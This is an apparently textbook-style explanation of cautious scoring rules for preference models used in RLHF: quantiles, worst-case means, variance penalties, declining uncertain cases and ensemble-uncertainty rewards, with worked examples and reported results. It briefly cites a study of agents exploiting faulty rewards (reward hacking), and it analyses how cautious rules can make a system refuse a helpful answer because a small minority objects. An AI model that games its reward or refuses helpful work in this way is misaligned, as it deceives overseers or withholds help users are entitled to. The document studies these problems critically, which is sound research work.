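If a developer averages a preference model's predicted distribution of judgements into one score, the model selects the same responses as one that predicts only the mean. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both averaged in this way when they used their models for reinforcement learning. Under Li and colleagues' rewards, for example, a response that everyone judges "not helpful, harmless" scores −1. A response that half of the people judge "helpful, harmless" (worth 1) and the other half judge "not helpful, harmful" (worth −3) also averages −1, so the score doesn't show that half the crowd finds the second response harmful.

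### Three cautious scoring rules

To tell the two responses apart, the developer needs a rule that gives bad judgements extra weight. One rule scores a response by a low quantile, such as the 10% quantile. Another uses the conditional value at risk, a finance term for the mean of the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of judgements. A third subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

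Each rating of the divided response lies 2 points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations gives −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The worst 10% of its ratings are all −3, so the other two rules both give −3. The table adds two more responses, one that a small minority finds harmful and one that everyone finds fairly good.

| Scoring rule | Everyone: −1 | Half: 1; half: −3 | 95%: 1; 5%: −3 | Everyone: 0.5 |
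|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10% quantile | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | −1 | −1.8 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

All three rules lower the score of the evenly divided response, but they differ in how they handle the rarer harm. Only 5% of people object to the risky response, so the 10% quantile does not capture their objections and scores that response above the safe one. The mean of the worst 10% includes the objectors and scores the safe response clearly higher. The third rule also scores the safe response higher, but only slightly.

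Another weakness of the standard deviation is that it penalises unusually high ratings as well as low ones. Suppose 90% of people rate a response 0.5 and 10% rate it 1. Its mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so the third rule gives it 0.49. A response that everyone rates 0.5 gets a higher score, 0.5, even though nobody rates the first response below 0.5. Under the other two rules, a response cannot score lower because some people rate it higher.

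If the predicted distribution is normal, all three rules subtract some number of standard deviations from the mean. The 1% quantile, used in one experiment below, is then 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Another experiment used a much milder penalty of 0.4 standard deviations, which gives roughly the 34% quantile.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues built a preference model for this kind of cautious scoring. Their method, distributional preference learning, learns from ordinary pairwise choices and is meant to represent variation caused by hidden context, such as which instructions the annotator followed.

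The method can output either a normal distribution (the mean-variance form, which Zhang and colleagues compared with their own model) or a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 (the categorical form). The categorical form uses the same loss as the nine-rating model, except that a tie counts as half a win, so the loss is 0.69 rather than infinite when the model is certain that both responses have the same value. To stabilise training, the researchers also gave the categorical model a small reward for spreading out its predictions, so some of its predicted spread may not come from the labels.

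Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both forms on Anthropic HH, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model trained on the pooled data isn't told which criterion applied to a given pair, but the prompts originally gave clues. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while annotators had written most of those in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The relabelling thus created part of the conflict in the final dataset, and that conflict was more between two sets of instructions than between people's values.

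To detect such a conflict, they calculated

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance).

If the means have a variance of 3 across responses, and the predicted variance averages 1, r² is 0.75. A lower r² indicates that more of the variation comes from something not in the text.

| Training labels | Mean-variance form | Categorical form |
|---|---|---|
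| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling the criteria lowered r² for both forms, so the measure did respond to the conflict. But the same helpfulness labels gave 0.89 with one form and 0.63 with the other, so neither number can be read as the share of variation due to hidden context. The measure also depends on how the predicted means vary between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine. A developer could use r² to compare datasets with the same kind of model, but not to decide whether a single dataset contains too much disagreement.

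The researchers then tested whether a low quantile would steer selection away from harmful answers. They used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts that other researchers had designed to get harmful answers from chatbots. The table shows how often each preference model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two responses was more helpful in the ordinary helpfulness test set. All the models started from Llama 2 7B, and the responses came from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so the figures don't show how current systems behave.

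| Preference model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, scored by the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
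| Categorical, scored by the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by a low quantile instead of the mean can change which one is chosen. For example, a mean-variance model might give a harmful but informative answer a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 1% quantile (−0.66, compared with −3.65).

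The categorical form scored by the quantile chose the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. The mean-variance form did so in 38 pairs, and a difference of nine is much weaker evidence. When scored by their means, both forms chose the harmful response more often than the Bradley–Terry model did, so part of the improvement from using the predicted spread only made up for this disadvantage.

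Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the caution did not harm performance on ordinary prompts. The categorical form was equally accurate under both scoring rules, but 2 points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model. For the mean-variance form, scoring by the quantile lowered accuracy by 2 points. These losses are modest given the reduction in harmful choices.

A developer who knows which criterion each annotator used can more simply train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores. The harmlessness model in the table made the worse choice in only seven pairs, so combining the scores might have worked better than using the quantile. The researchers point out that this information is often missing, for instance when annotators interpret the same instructions differently. Their method has an advantage in those cases, but the experiment tested it only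 where the criterion was known and then withheld.

### Declining a case and choosing a different response

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two uses of the diffusion model's predicted spread. The first was to let a developer decline to decide when the model was uncertain. For comparisons of two responses, they estimated the probability p that a score sampled for one would exceed a score sampled for the other, and defined uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 0.2 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5. For best-of-n selection, they used as the uncertainty the probability that the runner-up would score higher than the response with the highest mean. They then removed the most uncertain 30% of cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

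| Test on the RMB benchmark | All cases | Most certain 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, best-of-n | 65.67% | 72.15% |
| Harmlessness, best-of-n | 61.24% | 68.23% |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% |

On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, the average gain over five tasks was 2.81 points, ranging from 0.99 for a set of programming problems to 6.20 for mathematics. Declining more cases did not always improve accuracy. On one set of knowledge questions, accuracy rose to 63.66% when the model declined 20% of cases but fell to 62.85% when it declined 30%.

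In the second test, the model had to choose a response every time. Wang and colleagues compared choosing by the mean with choosing by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. On PPE Correctness, the second rule scored 0.06 to 0.18 points higher, depending on whether there were 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses to choose from. On RMB, with two or three candidates, it scored 0.24 to 0.38 points higher, which is at most about four more correct choices in a thousand.

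The two tests measure different things. Declining leaves the cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong to somebody else, but it does not improve any of the model's choices. In the helpfulness test on pairs, the model was right in 808 of every 1,000 cases when it decided them all. After declining 300, it was right in 617 of the remaining 700, so it would have been right in 191 of the declined cases, or 64%. If the developer settled those 300 by tossing a coin, the total would fall to about 767. Declining is therefore useful only if a better judge, such as a human reviewer, takes over or if giving no answer is acceptable.

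The penalty on the standard deviation can improve results only by changing which response is selected, and the evidence that it does so is thin. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main benchmark tests with ten random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.10 points on PPE Correctness and 0.07 on RMB. Some of the gains from the penalty are about that large. The comparison is rough, because the main tests differed from the selection tests and because part of the noise cancels out when both selection rules use the same samples. All nine settings showed a gain, but they share prompts and responses, so these results are not independent.

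Neither test establishes that the model's knowledge of human disagreement was responsible for its results. If two predicted distributions have similar spreads, the chance that one score exceeds the other depends almost entirely on the gap between their means. A developer might therefore do as well by using an ordinary preference model and declining to judge the pairs with the smallest margins. Checking this requires running both methods on the same cases. In PPE Correctness, an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so the useful signal was the model's uncertainty about its own judgement. A test of whether the method avoids risky responses would select responses under each rule and count how many people found the chosen ones harmful.

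### Penalties for the model's own uncertainty

Other researchers explicitly penalise uncertainty about the score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten preference models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the type of prompt, so the scores typically differed from their average by about 2 points. Some of this variation cancels out when two responses are compared, because a model may score all responses high or all of them low. The variance of the difference in score between a preferred and a rejected response averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

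Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that training leaves the language model no better, by the true reward, than it was at the start. This is a property of a training run, whereas risk in the sense used so far is a property of a response. Assuming that errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, they prove which small update to the language model makes this probability lowest. In the practical version, the training score for each response is

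(reward − c) / variance,

where the variance is that of the ensemble's scores and c is an average of the rewards for the same prompt, giving more weight to rewards with less variance.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and variances of 4, 1 and 1. One method subtracts the average reward, weighted by inverse variance, from each reward and divides the result by that response's variance. The weighted average here is 1.67, so the new scores are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67, and the first response ties with the second. A more common method subtracts a multiple of the variance from each reward. If the multiple is 0.1, the scores are 2.6, 1.9 and 0.9, and the first response stays ahead.

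They compared the methods by training two language models with PPO, using an ensemble of twenty small preference models. The table shows the estimated probability (%) that training made the language model worse, for three limits on how far it could move from its starting point.

| Language model and reward | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, plain reward | 15.5 | 20.2 | 37.8 |
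| Pythia 1.4B, variance subtracted | 15.7 | 20.3 | 37.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain reward | 27.7 | 47.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, variance subtracted | 26.7 | 46.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, divided by variance | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Dividing by the variance helped most when the language model could move far from its starting point, and subtracting it hardly helped. The "true" reward in these tests was another preference model's score, so the results show better protection against one model's errors, as judged by a second model.

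The variance in this method measures how much the models' predictions differ, not how much people disagree about a response. Suppose all twenty models have learned that half the crowd rates a response 1 and half rates it −3. If each model outputs the mean, they all return −1, the variance is zero, and the method treats the response as certain. The models' predictions may also differ widely for an unusual response that every person would like.

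Dividing by the variance is not consistently cautious. If the rewards in the example are 1, 2 and 3, but the variance of 4 now belongs to the lowest, the scores become −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. The response with the lowest reward now ties with the middle one because the ensemble's predictions for it varied more. This makes sense as a correction for noisy scores, but a developer worried about harm might want a suspected danger to count fully until somebody has checked it.

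*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses both kinds of spread. The method calculates the disagreement within an ensemble and the variance among annotators separately, and reduces the influence of rewards when either is high. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. But the three annotators were simulated, so the result offers little guidance on real disagreement about an AI system's responses.

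### Comparing scores across a whole dataset

The phrase "distributional preference" can also refer to the distribution of scores across many responses. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) train a language model without a separate preference model. A response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. They aim for first-order stochastic dominance, in which every quantile of the preferred responses' scores is at least as high as the same quantile of the rejected responses' scores.

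To measure how far the model falls short, they sort the preferred scores and the rejected scores separately, then match the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The loss is the average penalty over these matched scores, for example log(1 + exp(−difference)), where the difference is the preferred score minus the rejected score. For a convex penalty like this one, sorting gives the matching with the lowest average penalty, so it solves the optimal-transport problem without a search.

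Suppose a dataset has two prompts. For the first, the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected response 3. For the second, they score 4 and 0. After sorting, the preferred scores are 1 and 4 and the rejected scores are 0 and 3, so the preferred scores dominate. The average loss is only 0.31, even though the model ranks the responses to the first prompt in the wrong order. If the loss compared responses to the same prompt, it would be 1.07. The main advantage of the sorted version is that it needs no pairs, so it works when a developer has only separate collections of good and bad responses. Melnyk and colleagues also have a version for paired data. It compares the trained model's gaps between preferred and rejected responses with the starting model's gaps, again after sorting them across the dataset.

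In both versions, each response or pair contributes a single number. If half the crowd admires a response and half finds it harmful, its label places it in one collection without recording the split. Li and colleagues' loss also uses optimal transport, but it moves probability between people's verdicts on one response.

Stochastic dominance would be useful for comparing two such sets of judgements. If one response's judgements dominate another's, that response cannot rank lower on any quantile or on the mean of the worst cases. It can rank lower when 0.4 standard deviations are subtracted from the mean, as in the example where a tenth of the crowd rated a response higher and nobody rated it lower.

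### Who can veto an answer

A cautious rule may let a small minority block answers that help almost everyone. Suppose 95% of people rate an accurate answer about vaccines 1, as helpful and harmless, and the 5% who oppose vaccination rate it −3, as useless and harmful. Everyone rates a refusal −1. The 1% quantile is −3 for the answer and −1 for the refusal, so the system refuses. Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about extreme preferences therefore applies to their own rule. A group that knows the rule could also rate answers as harmful just to suppress them.

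Annotator errors can have the same effect. If 2% of annotators mistakenly choose "not helpful, harmful" whatever they read, and the model predicts this correctly, the 1% quantile is −3 for every response, so the rule cannot rank them.

The strength of the veto depends on the rule. For the vaccine answer, the mean of the worst 10% is −1, level with the refusal, while the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations is 0.45, well above the refusal. The developer can also limit what the veto covers. Zhang and colleagues traced disagreement to verbosity more often than to safety, so a penalty on all disagreement would often punish a response for its length. With a model that predicts response categories, the developer can instead penalize only the predicted share of harmful verdicts. This would protect answers that people disagree about only as a matter of taste, but it wouldn't protect the vaccine answer.

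The reply to the objection is that averaging also determines whose judgement counts. In the admissions chatbot example, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the users might come from high-income families. Suppose that each of them loses 1 point of value if the chatbot mentions the grant, while each low-income student loses 10 if it doesn't. Pairwise votes favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20. The mean value is higher if the chatbot mentions it (−0.8 against −2), and so is the 10% quantile (−1 against −10). If the low-income students lost only 3 points each, the mean would be higher for leaving the grant out (−0.6 against −0.8), but the quantile would still be higher for mentioning it. Training on votes ranks responses by their Borda count, so it ignores the size of the loss in both cases.

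Averaging rewards can also let a minority block a response, and the developer's choice of rewards determines how large that minority must be. With a reward of −3 for harm, refusing the vaccine question has the higher mean reward only if more than half the crowd objects to the answer. With a reward of −30, objections from 6.5% are enough.
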